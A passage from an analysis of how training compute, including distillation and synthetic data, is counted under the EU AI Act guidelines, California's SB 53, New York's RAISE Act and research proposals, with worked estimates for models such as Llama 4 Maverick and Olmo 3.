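In its *GPAI Consultation* response to the European Commission in 2025, the German research institute FIZ Karlsruhe complained that it was unclear how far distillation counted towards the limit. The annex to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, answers much of that question. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

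The general rule is to count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The annex then deals with two cases explicitly:

- **Synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible.** The passes that generated it count, including those for discarded samples. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count, because the provider needed all of them to find those ten.
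- **Combined or inherited weights.** If a provider merges several models' weights, or starts from existing weights, the compute used to train those weights counts.

The Commission thus rejected the experts' advice on private synthetic data, but its list of exclusions is closer to their views. The table gives each side's reasons, with a dash where a side stated none.

| Compute that need not count | The Commission's reason | The experts' reason |
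| --- | --- | --- |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | It may be indistinguishable from other public data | It is reusable and hard to trace to a model |
| Training the parent models used in distillation | – | Nobody can reliably convert a teacher's training into a student's gains |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | – | The same |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | They help only through lessons that people learn | They advance the field in general, as earlier research does |
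| Evaluations and red-teaming (testing a model by attacking it) | They don't make the model more capable | – |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | – | – |

The last item refers to recalculating intermediate results that a chip has discarded. The Commission probably excludes this because it adds operations without changing the model.

Providers may use either the hardware method or a calculation from the model's architecture. The estimate must be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement. The Commission allows this margin because providers often have to estimate compute before training ends. If a provider reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, and the annex has no rule for a range that crosses the threshold.

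Erben and colleagues wanted providers to report both methods and use the geometric mean, though their annex recommends the harmonic mean. The difference is small but can matter near 10^25. For estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, the geometric mean is just above 10^25 and the harmonic mean is just below it.

The Commission also allows 6ND for "large" dense models, defined as those with many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. Practically every language model meets that condition. The definition looks like a mistake, because in the paper the Commission cites, the condition applies to the model's width, which is much smaller than its parameter count. With texts of a million tokens, typical models would fail the stricter condition, and 6ND could be noticeably too low.

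### Two definitions of training compute

The annex defines "training compute" in two ways. The term means the cumulative count described above when applied to a model with systemic risk or used to decide whether a model has systemic risk. For every other general-purpose model, it means only the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates".

One model can therefore have two compute figures. Suppose its own training took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and generating private synthetic data took another 10^24. The provider compares the total, 9 × 10^24, with the threshold and finds that the model is below it. From then on, the model's training compute is 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

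The narrower definition also seems to apply to the Commission's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Above that level, the Commission generally treats a model that can generate language as general-purpose, which brings duties on documentation, copyright and training data. Training the 3-billion-parameter student from the first section took 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and the teacher's scoring took another 1.2 × 10^23. The student therefore exceeds the threshold only if scoring contributes "directly" to parameter updates.

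Erben and colleagues use almost the same phrase and include a frozen teacher's scoring in it. The European Commission doesn't say whether it would include that scoring. Two of its unnamed examples have the same parameter and token counts as Alibaba's smallest Qwen3 models, which learned from larger models after pretraining. The Commission calculates the training compute for both using 6ND alone. This suggests that it reads the phrase more narrowly, although it may have just left out a small term.

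The Commission doesn't explain the split either. The Act uses the word "cumulative" in connection with the 10^25 threshold, so the simpler definition may be meant to spare smaller developers from having to trace synthetic data.

### Scoring passes and rollouts

The text is clearer for the 10^25 threshold. The annex does not mention a teacher's scoring passes, but they contribute to the student's capabilities, so the general rule covers them. The exclusion for distillation applies only to compute used to train the parent. By the same reasoning, the passes in which a reward model grades answers also count, even though the reward model's training is exempt.

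Rollouts also count under the general rule. The rule on private synthetic data should cover them too, unless the provider publishes them, because they are text that a model generates for training. Under that rule, rollouts that the provider discards would also count, including groups in which every attempt earned the same reward.

For most models, the EU's cumulative count is therefore close to a generation-inclusive count, except that it leaves out the compute used to generate public synthetic data. It includes the compute behind text bought from a data company or generated through another company's paid service, because the annex makes no exception based on who ran the generator. A provider may be unable to estimate that compute to within 30%, but the margin applies to the total, so a large error in a small item has little effect.

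Codistillation is harder to classify because the same passes through Behemoth both trained Behemoth and supplied Maverick's targets. Compute used to train a distillation parent need not count toward Maverick's total, but compute used to produce its targets should. The annex has no rule for passes that do both, and whether they are counted could determine whether Maverick exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

The line between discarded samples and failed experiments is also unclear. If a provider generates 100 answers and keeps ten, the compute for all 100 counts. If it generates ten datasets, tests a small model on each and keeps the best, it could call the other nine failed experiments and leave them out. But the Commission counts the 90 rejected answers because the provider needed them to find the good ones, and that reason applies equally to the nine rejected datasets.

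### Publishing a corpus removes its compute

Suppose a provider trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 2 × 10^24 to generate a private corpus. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold. If the provider makes the corpus public, it need not count the compute used to generate it, and the total falls to 9 × 10^24, even though the training and the resulting model are the same.

The exemption makes sense for a corpus that someone else published long ago, but the Commission's reason for it doesn't apply to a provider that has just generated the corpus itself.

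*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* also recommends exempting open resources that a developer gets free from others, partly because anyone can use them. But it suggests counting anything the developer itself released recently, for example in the six months before the model's development began. The Commission makes no such exception. It also doesn't say when the data must become public, or whether a developer that publishes only the selected samples can leave out the compute spent on the rejected ones.

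Publishing the corpus lets competitors train on it too. That may deter a company whose synthetic data is a commercial advantage, but not one that already planned to publish, as NVIDIA did with many of its datasets.

Erben and colleagues warned against treating synthetic data differently depending on whether a company generated it or acquired it elsewhere, since either kind can improve a model. The Commission's distinction between public and private data creates a similar difference, but leaving out private data as well as public data would have contradicted Recital 111.

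### Averaged and distilled specialists

The rules treat the two ways of merging specialist teachers differently. For example, a base model might use 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and ten specialists might each use another 10^23 FLOP for reinforcement learning.

If the provider averages the specialists' weights, all their training counts:

9.5 × 10^24 + 10 × 10^23 = 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP

If the provider instead distils them into another copy of the base model, their training need not count. Using the cost formula from the previous section, and assuming that the student learns from as many tokens as each specialist did, distillation takes 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP:

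9.5 × 10^24 + 1.25 × 10^23 = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP

The second project used more compute than the first but falls below the threshold. The difference could matter for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose training compute is just under 10^25 FLOP.

The exclusion for distillation parents seems to cover the specialists even if they count as the same model as the final one, because it applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". Without that wording, one could argue that the general rule includes the specialists' training as part of the final model's own development, since the European Commission treats everything a provider does after a large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle.

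The shared pretraining must count, although that phrase, read literally, could exempt it. The student starts from the pretrained weights, and the annex counts inherited weights. The sensible reading is to count the shared pretraining once and leave out the compute used to train each specialist after the copies separated. For weight merging, Erben and colleagues also recommend counting a shared base once.

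A provider that averages specialists first and then distils them, as Liang and colleagues did, would have to count their training.

### Does a distilled model inherit its teacher's compute?

The law firm DLA Piper gives a different account of distillation in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). It says that the compute counted for distilled and quantised versions of a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP must include the original's compute. (Quantising a model means storing its weights with fewer digits.) On this reading, a small model distilled from a large general-purpose model would be general-purpose too, however little compute its own training took.

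This is correct for a quantised version, because its weights come from the original and the Commission regards later changes by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. It is also correct for a student that starts from the original's weights, perhaps after the developer has removed some layers.

The annex contradicts DLA Piper for a student that starts from new weights, because it lists the training of distillation parents as compute that need not be counted. The student's total includes the compute used for the teacher's scoring and for any private text the teacher wrote, but not for the teacher's pretraining.

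DLA Piper's conclusion could still hold for some students, for a different reason. The European Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and says it understands "model" broadly. If a provider distilled a small model from its own large one without substantial pretraining, the Commission might treat both as the same model. The student would then share the large model's status without anyone adding the teacher's compute to the student's total. This is much less plausible for Maverick or Gemma 3, which were pretrained on trillions of tokens, or for a student whose teacher belongs to another company.

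### Modified models and the one-third rule

A different rule applies when a company modifies someone else's model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the company generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed threshold would treat similar modifications differently depending on the model's size.

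The earlier draft, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), had a similar rule for companies modifying their own models, but the final version drops it. A provider's own later training now counts as part of the original model's lifecycle, however much compute it uses, and the provider has to keep tracking the cumulative total. This is slightly at odds with Recital 111, which refers only to activities before deployment.

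Modifiers who don't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it use a fixed limit instead. If the original has systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Otherwise it is a third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The second limit can be far too strict. If the original took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the normal limit would be 2 × 10^24, but if its developer didn't disclose the compute and modifiers couldn't estimate it, their limit would be 60 times lower.

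Few modifications use close to a third of the original model's training compute. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model used less than 0.1%. DLA Piper has seen fine-tuning quickly change a model's capabilities with far less than a third, and suggests that such a modifier might still become a provider. That is possible because the one-third figure is only an indication. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* presents exceeding a third as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider.

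Splitting a modification into smaller steps may not avoid the rule. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises companies to keep a running total, because successive changes could add up to a new model.

A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified model is legally presumed to have it too, and the modifier must meet all the duties for such models.

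### What providers have to disclose

The Act's disclosure rules make little of this public. A provider that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP must report the compute to the Commission, to two significant figures, and explain the estimate. Providers must also give regulators, on request, technical documentation that covers the training process and the computing resources used. Open-source providers are exempt from that documentation unless their model has systemic risk.

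Every provider of a general-purpose model, open-source or not, must publish a summary of the model's training content. The Commission published the template for this summary on 24 July 2025 (Clifford Chance, *GPAI Guidelines Insights*, 2025). The template has a section on synthetic data that the provider generated or had others generate, including for distillation. In that section, providers name the models that generated the data if those models are on the market, and give general information about any others.

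That can identify a hidden teacher more reliably than the writing-style tests described earlier, but it doesn't reveal how much compute the teacher used.

### Revision and enforcement in 2026

Many more models now reach the 10^25 threshold, so there is pressure to raise it. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26, so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Even Behemoth's training compute is usually estimated at less than 10^26. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

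A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The EU did amend the AI Act that summer, through a regulation that took effect on 27 July. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) says the regulation aims to simplify implementation and reduce overlap with other laws.

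Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models, require changes or a recall, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those discussions are not enough.

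The power to demand information matters most for the compute behind distillation and synthetic data, because a provider's records can show which models generated its training text and how much of that text it discarded. But the records may not expose a false report. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the hardware-based and architecture-based estimates, checking them against cloud companies' records, and investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, however, which makes cloud records harder to obtain. The performance check would also flag many distilled models whose providers had followed the rules, because a teacher model can raise a student's scores without its own training compute being counted.

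## American laws and research proposals: from the final run to the whole project

California and New York have laws for the most advanced AI models, which apply above 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Neither law mentions teacher models or synthetic data in its two-sentence definition of the compute to count. Researchers have proposed counting anything from pretraining alone to every computation in a model's history, and some people would rather measure something other than compute.

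### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. According to the unofficial copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this total includes compute for the original training run and for any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an existing model.

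The law counts computing "for" these stages, which is broader than computing that updates the weights, so the natural reading includes rollouts, even discarded ones. The law is less clear about distillation. If a teacher scores text while the student trains, the scoring is arguably part of the student's training run, but a developer that stored the teacher's probabilities in advance could call that data preparation. The definition doesn't seem to cover training the teacher or generating synthetic text.

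Suppose a company trains a teacher with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and never releases it. It then distils a student, using 3 × 10^25 operations to train the student and 2 × 10^25 for the teacher's scoring. Even counting the scoring, the student's total is half the threshold, so the company doesn't have to publish a transparency report when it releases the student. The company is still a "frontier developer" because it trained the teacher, so it has to report serious safety incidents involving the teacher. If its revenue exceeds $500 million a year, it also has to publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using the teacher internally.

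*California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) warns that developers could bypass SB 53 by distilling a large teacher into a smaller model, and suggests that California may need to count the teacher's compute too. The example shows that this bypass is only partial when a company trains its own teacher above the threshold. It works much better if another company trained the teacher.

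Curl also points out that the law seems to count a base model's pretraining towards a fine-tuned version. A large company such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, might therefore become a frontier developer by adapting one for customer service. It might not know that it had, since Alibaba doesn't always disclose its training compute. The Qwen3 models described earlier are far below 10^26, so for them the problem is hypothetical. Curl would keep the cumulative count but apply the law only to companies with a substantial AI development business.

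The law only lets California's Department of Technology recommend that the legislature change the definition, although Curl writes that the department can update it. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and public input closed on 1 June 2026, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Adding the teacher's compute would make coverage harder to predict, determine and verify, especially when the teacher belongs to someone else.

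### New York's distillation clause

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 did cover distilled models. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, a model could qualify as a frontier model in two ways:

1. It took more than 10^26 operations to train, at a compute cost of more than $100 million.
2. Its developer made it by "knowledge distillation" from a model of the first kind, at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

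A student inherits its teacher's legal status, so nobody has to decide how much of the teacher's compute belongs to each student or add up their FLOP. The $5 million test covers only the final training run, priced at average US cloud rates. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $5 million pays for about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The clause had several gaps. It defined distillation as supervised training of a smaller model on a larger one, or on its output, to reach similar capabilities. Ordinary logit and text distillation fit this definition if the student was good enough. On-policy distillation may not have counted as supervised, and a specialist teacher the same size as its student was not larger. A student of a student was not covered, because the teacher had to qualify by the first route. Llama 4 would not have been covered either, since Behemoth's compute is usually estimated at only about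 half of 10^26.

The duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a start-up that had trained only one $6 million student model would have had none.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. An amending bill in the New York State Senate (2026) then removed the clause by repealing the whole article and replacing it with one that uses California's definition almost word for word and doesn't mention distillation. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). The original text was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, so on these dates it was in force for about a week. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York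 Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the two states now use the same compute threshold.

The amended law does let a new state office add reporting requirements, so New York could still ask developers about their teachers.

California had also considered a separate rule for models derived from other models, but SB 53 does not include one. The California State Assembly's *SB 1047*, an analysis of a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, describes a second threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a model the bill already covered.

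### Distillation in Congress

Several bills introduced in Congress in 2026 treat distillation as a form of theft. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) aims to stop foreign adversaries from extracting "key technical features" of closed American models. It would require assessments of such attacks, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In August, four senators introduced a bill with a similar purpose, the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026). *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported in October on a third bill, which would have NIST, the federal standards agency, work on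 countering such attacks.

The stated aims of these bills concern who may use a teacher model and have little to do with how much compute a student model's developer should report. Assessments of the attacks could still produce useful numbers, because a company that knows how many tokens its model generated for an account can estimate the compute used to generate them.

The FRONTIER Act, which six representatives from both parties introduced on 23 July, is the bill closest to the state laws. According to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), it would set requirements for developers of advanced models based on their size. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's definition of a frontier model with small changes, and that definition doesn't mention teacher models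 either. If Congress passed the bill, California would find it harder to add them to its own definition, because its Department of Technology has to align its recommendations with a federal definition where that suits the state law's purposes.

None of this is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

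### Counting pretraining only

The narrowest of the research proposals comes from Heim and Koessler (2024), whose paper has the same main title as the study by Erben and colleagues, *Training Compute Thresholds*. They would count pretraining and leave out everything after it, for three reasons:

- The scaling laws that link compute to performance describe pretraining compute, so there is no empirical basis for a threshold on the cumulative total.
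- Fine-tuning is small. It usually takes about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and about 14% in the largest case they know of, apart from a small robotics model.
- Developers and their customers fine-tune the same model many times, and measuring every version again would be a heavy burden.

The growth of reinforcement learning weakens the first reason. The curves that Khatri and colleagues fitted, described earlier, predict a model's pass rate from its reinforcement learning compute. But no scaling law yet predicts performance from the total of pretraining and reinforcement learning FLOP.

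Whether the second reason still holds depends on whether compute is measured in GPU-hours or FLOP. Olmo 3.1 Think's reinforcement learning was near the top of Heim and Koessler's range by GPU-hours, at 13% of pretraining, but probably near the bottom by FLOP. So the public records don't refute the claim for FLOP, but they come mostly from open-weight developers. OpenAI's reinforcement learning has reportedly grown much faster than its records can show. If it ever uses as many FLOP as pretraining, counting only pretraining will miss half of their combined total.

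The third is a good reason to leave out customers' fine-tuning, but it hardly applies to a developer's own reinforcement learning before release, which is a large, planned job with its own records.

Heim and Koessler have a better argument. They cite a figure that improvements after pretraining can be worth as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. An improvement worth a factor of five would make a model pretrained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP comparable to one trained with 2.5 × 10^26. But even if the extra work took 14% as much compute as pretraining, a cumulative count would rise only to 5.7 × 10^25, so including that work barely corrects the problem. Heim and Koessler would instead allow for such gains when choosing the threshold, and test the improved model.

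They also think the exact method of measurement isn't critical, because training compute grows about fourfold every year. That is reasonable for an error of a factor of two, which equals six months of growth, but it is a poor reason to leave out the compute used to train a teacher model. Training Behemoth, Maverick's teacher, took about 23 times as much compute as training Maverick, which equals more than two years of growth.

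### Industry practice

Heim and Koessler refer to a 2024 brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large technology companies, for the details of measurement. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* compares its recommendations with that brief and with the European Commission's draft guidelines. Like the brief, it recommends letting developers use reasonable estimates and leave out open resources.

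Its main objection is that the brief permits what it calls the "distillation loophole", in which a developer trains a model efficiently on a teacher model's outputs and doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher. It also objects to practices that one or both of the earlier documents recommend, including counting only end-to-end training and leaving out discarded branches of a run.

There is a case for the narrower practice, because a developer can read the compute of one training run from its own logs, and a branch abandoned after a fault contributes nothing to the released weights. But a developer could deliberately run five branches and keep the best. The other four would then serve the same purpose as the rejected samples that the Commission counts for private synthetic data.

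*Practical Principles* cites the Commission's draft guidelines in support of counting teacher models. The final guidelines exempt the training of those models, which brings the Commission closer to the industry's position.

### Counting the whole project

The seven principles would replace these narrower counts with nearly everything the developer spends on a model:

1. **Count all of a project's costs and compute.** This includes preparing data, training teachers, and even multiplications by zero that the hardware performed but the result didn't need.
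2. **Exclude open resources that already exist.** Developers wouldn't count the compute behind data or models that they obtained free, though they would count what they buy from other companies or pay partners to do.
3. **Exclude work done only to reduce risks to society.** Training a model to refuse criminal requests could qualify. Preference training that also raises benchmark scores would not.
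4. **Allow reasonable estimates.** A developer that queries another company's closed model won't know exactly how much compute that took.
5. **Require itemised reports.** Developers would list each activity with its calculation and justify every estimate and exemption, much as companies do in financial accounts.
6. **Set separate thresholds for cost and compute.** Text written by people is expensive but takes no FLOP, while text written by models is cheap but takes a lot, so a developer could shift between them to stay under a single threshold.
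7. **Update the thresholds and standards regularly**, for example every three or six months.

The best argument for counting this broadly is that any narrower count gives developers a reason to move compute into uncounted work. The paper's main example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of about $6 million leaves out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a model used to train V3. But DeepSeek later reported a cost of $294,000 for R1, which would add only about 5% to the budget. DeepSeek's experiments before V3's final training run could easily have cost more than that, and the first principle would count those too.

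Because of the second principle, the first closes only part of the loophole. A company that distils its own teacher model has to count the compute used to train that teacher. If it queries Claude instead, it counts the compute for answering the queries, but apparently not the compute for training Claude, since it didn't do that training. If it downloads DeepSeek-R1, it counts nothing for the teacher. One reason the paper gives for this exemption is that records for open models and datasets are often unreliable. The paper suggests excluding a developer's own recent releases from the exemption, which would stop a company from publishing a half-trained base model and then leaving that model's compute out of the count for the finished one.

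The separate cost threshold helps when a developer pays to use another company's model as a teacher. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, the 130 billion tokens assumed earlier for MiniMax would cost $1.3 million, and an auditor could check that against invoices without knowing how large Claude is. The price probably also includes a small contribution to Claude's training costs, so it works a little like a shared-cost count.

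Shared research is the weak point of a project count. The paper accepts that nobody can say exactly how much of a company's basic research belongs to one model, and relies on the itemised reports to show how each company decided what to count. It also acknowledges that the reports would be a burden and could expose sensitive information.

### How large a project count would be

Denain and Wu, whose utilisation assumptions appear in the section on Olmo 3, estimated what share of three companies' spending on research and development compute went on the final training runs of released models. They took MiniMax's and Z.ai's total spending from the documents the companies published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and used an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI. The last column below follows from their percentages.

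| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Total spending as a multiple of final runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, models the companies never released and other research. For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu matched each period's spending with the models released about three months later, since most of the spending on a model comes before its release. The results are rough. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Z.ai's spending figure covers only rented compute, so it leaves out any research on the company's own machines.

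These are shares of money, and the shares of FLOP are probably different. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a final run does, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Suppose OpenAI's final runs reached 30% utilisation and everything else reached 10%, on chips that cost the same per hour:

(9.6 × 30) / (9.6 × 30 + 90.4 × 10) = 24%

A count of the whole project's FLOP would then be about four times the count for the final runs, instead of ten times. The utilisation figures are only illustrative.

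The totals also cover whole companies, each of which released several models, so they don't give a project count for any single model. A regulator that adopted a project count would have to reconsider thresholds such as 10^25 and 10^26, which lawmakers set with training in mind.

A project count also favours followers, because a company that learns from published methods or trains on a leader's outputs can skip experiments that the leader had to run. Denain and Wu note that MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, as does Anthropic's accusation that MiniMax distilled Claude on a large scale. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the matter.

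### Following every input

The widest count includes computation done by other companies. One early proposal for international limits on training runs would add up every computation in a model's causal history, including the computation behind any base model it starts from, any model that wrote some of its training data, and the models used to make those models. For the German and English model described earlier, the total would include the compute behind Phi-4 and, through it, GPT-4o.

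As with specialists copied from one base model, each computation should appear only once in such a count.

The proposal wouldn't require developers to trace an input further back if they could prove that it existed before September 2021, or if it was just random starting values. It also weights operations by numerical precision, so that an 8-bit multiplication counts as 1 and a 16-bit one as 1.2. The other conventions count them equally.

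A recursive count leaves no obvious way to hide a teacher, whether by renting it, publishing its outputs or passing them through an intermediate model, but it would be almost impossible to do. Web pages written since 2021 contain text from many models, usually unlabelled, and a developer that trained on a recent crawl would strictly have to count the compute behind all of them. The totals for new models would then be enormous and very similar, because most of each total would come from the same few large models, so a threshold based on them would do little to distinguish one model from another. Developers could avoid the problem by training only on older text, but their models would then lack recent information.

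### Measuring something other than a model's compute

Regulators could apply rules to companies instead of individual models. *Practical Principles* raises this option for developers whose models differ only by a small amount of fine-tuning, and also suggests regulating families of models. The state laws already do this in part, since their heaviest duties depend on a company's revenue. With rules for whole companies, regulators wouldn't need to divide a teacher's compute among its students or decide whether a specialist is a separate model. But a company's size is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. Airbnb has more than enough revenue to qualify, while a small company using another developer's strong model as a teacher might not. A regulator that wants to test for dangerous abilities would also still have to choose which models to test.

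Capability tests are a more direct measure than compute of what regulators care about, and they work the same way whether a model learned from a teacher, from synthetic text or from its own attempts. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use them only as a second step, because tests are expensive and a developer can't run them until it has trained the model, whereas it can estimate compute while planning the run. They would use a compute threshold to pick out models that deserve attention, and capability tests to decide which safeguards each one needs. But under this arrangement, nobody has to test a distilled model whose own pretraining compute is below the threshold, however capable its teacher made it.

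A newer idea is to measure how well a model predicts text. In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, as The Next Web (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which is calculated from the same loss that scaling laws predict:

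perplexity = e^L

Here L is the model's average loss per token, measured with natural logarithms. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Calculating perplexity requires no information about teachers or discarded data. If a teacher improved the student's predictions, the student's perplexity falls, regardless of who paid for the teacher.

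Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which included the company's own figures and an offer to collaborate. Kaplan argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection fits DeepSeek's results, since reinforcement learning made R1-Zero far better at competition mathematics without rewarding it for predicting ordinary text.

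## The same models counted under each convention

Nearly every rule and proposal in the last two sections depends on a FLOP figure, and the five conventions from the first section can give very different figures for the same model. The table applies the conventions to four real models and a made-up one. The DeepSeek-R1 student is the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The made-up student has 3 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens generated by a 30-billion-parameter model. The developer kept one in ten of the candidate outputs.

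| Model | Weight-update | Generation-inclusive | Lineage | Shared-cost | Project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.2 × 10^24 | 4.8 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 | 5.7 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | Not public |
| DeepSeek-R1 student | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 6.8 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^24 | Not public |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24, plus final distillation | Not public, but above 9.7 × 10^24 | 9.8 × 10^24 to 1.07 × 10^25 | Same as lineage | Not public |
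| Olmo 3 32B Think | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.2 to 1.5 × 10^24 | At least 8 × 10^24 | Not public | 4 to 7 × 10^24 for the whole Olmo 3 family |
| Made-up 3-billion student | 1.8 × 10^22 | 6.2 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 8.9 × 10^23 | – |

The shared-cost column splits each teacher's training compute equally among the released models that depended on it. Behemoth's is split between two models, R1's among seven (R1 itself and its six students), and the made-up teacher's among an assumed ten. The column counts V4-Pro's specialists in full, on the assumption that they taught only V4-Pro. V4-Pro's lineage figure also assumes that post-training used 10% as much compute as pretraining, as for V3.2.

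For Maverick, with 80% of the scoring shared with Behemoth's own training, the arithmetic is:

- Weight-update: 6 × 17 billion × 22 trillion = 2.2 × 10^24
- Generation-inclusive: add 2.5 × 10^24 for the extra scoring passes alone, or 1.27 × 10^25 for all of them
- Lineage: 2.2 × 10^24 + 2.5 × 10^24 + 5.2 × 10^25 = 5.7 × 10^25
- Shared-cost: 4.8 × 10^24 + (5.2 × 10^25) / 2 = 3.1 × 10^25

For the R1 student:

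- Weight-update: 3.5 × 10^24 for Alibaba's base model, plus about 2 × 10^21 for fine-tuning
- Generation-inclusive: add at most about 2 × 10^21
- Lineage: add 3.3 × 10^24 for DeepSeek's base model and 9 × 10^21 for reinforcement learning
- Shared-cost: 3.5 × 10^24 + (3.3 × 10^24) / 7 = 3.9 × 10^24

The models' ranking changes from column to column. V4-Pro has the largest weight-update count, more than four times Maverick's, but Maverick's lineage count is more than five times V4-Pro's. The counts don't always increase from left to right either. Olmo 3's lineage figure is higher than its project figure because it includes the 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP that Alibaba used for Qwen3 32B, the model that graded Olmo's chat answers. Someone who doesn't regard a grader as a teacher would leave out that compute, but would then have to trace the models that wrote Olmo's synthetic reasoning examples.

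### The one project count

Olmo 3 is the only model here with a usable project figure. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* gives the H100-hours that Ai2 used for the whole family. It separates final runs from development, which includes experiments, failed runs and trials of different settings.

| Stage | H100-hours | Share spent on development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 4.07 million | 68.5% |
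| Mid-training and data mixing | 2.48 million | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.30 million | 92.9% |
| DPO | 0.07 million | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.41 million | 92% |
| Total | 8.34 million | 82.2% |

Converting these hours to FLOP requires a guess at utilisation. The 32B model's pretraining FLOP and hours imply an average of about 28% of the chips' peak, including time lost to crashes. If the development work before reinforcement learning and DPO ran equally efficiently, the project took about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. At half that efficiency, the total is about 4 × 10^24. The final base models account for about 1.4 × 10^24, so the project took three to five times as much compute as they did when measured in FLOP, compared with 5.6 times in chip-hours. These figures exclude the data generation on Frontier, which would add about 4 × 10^23 FLOP at 12% of peak.

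### Where the convention changes the legal result

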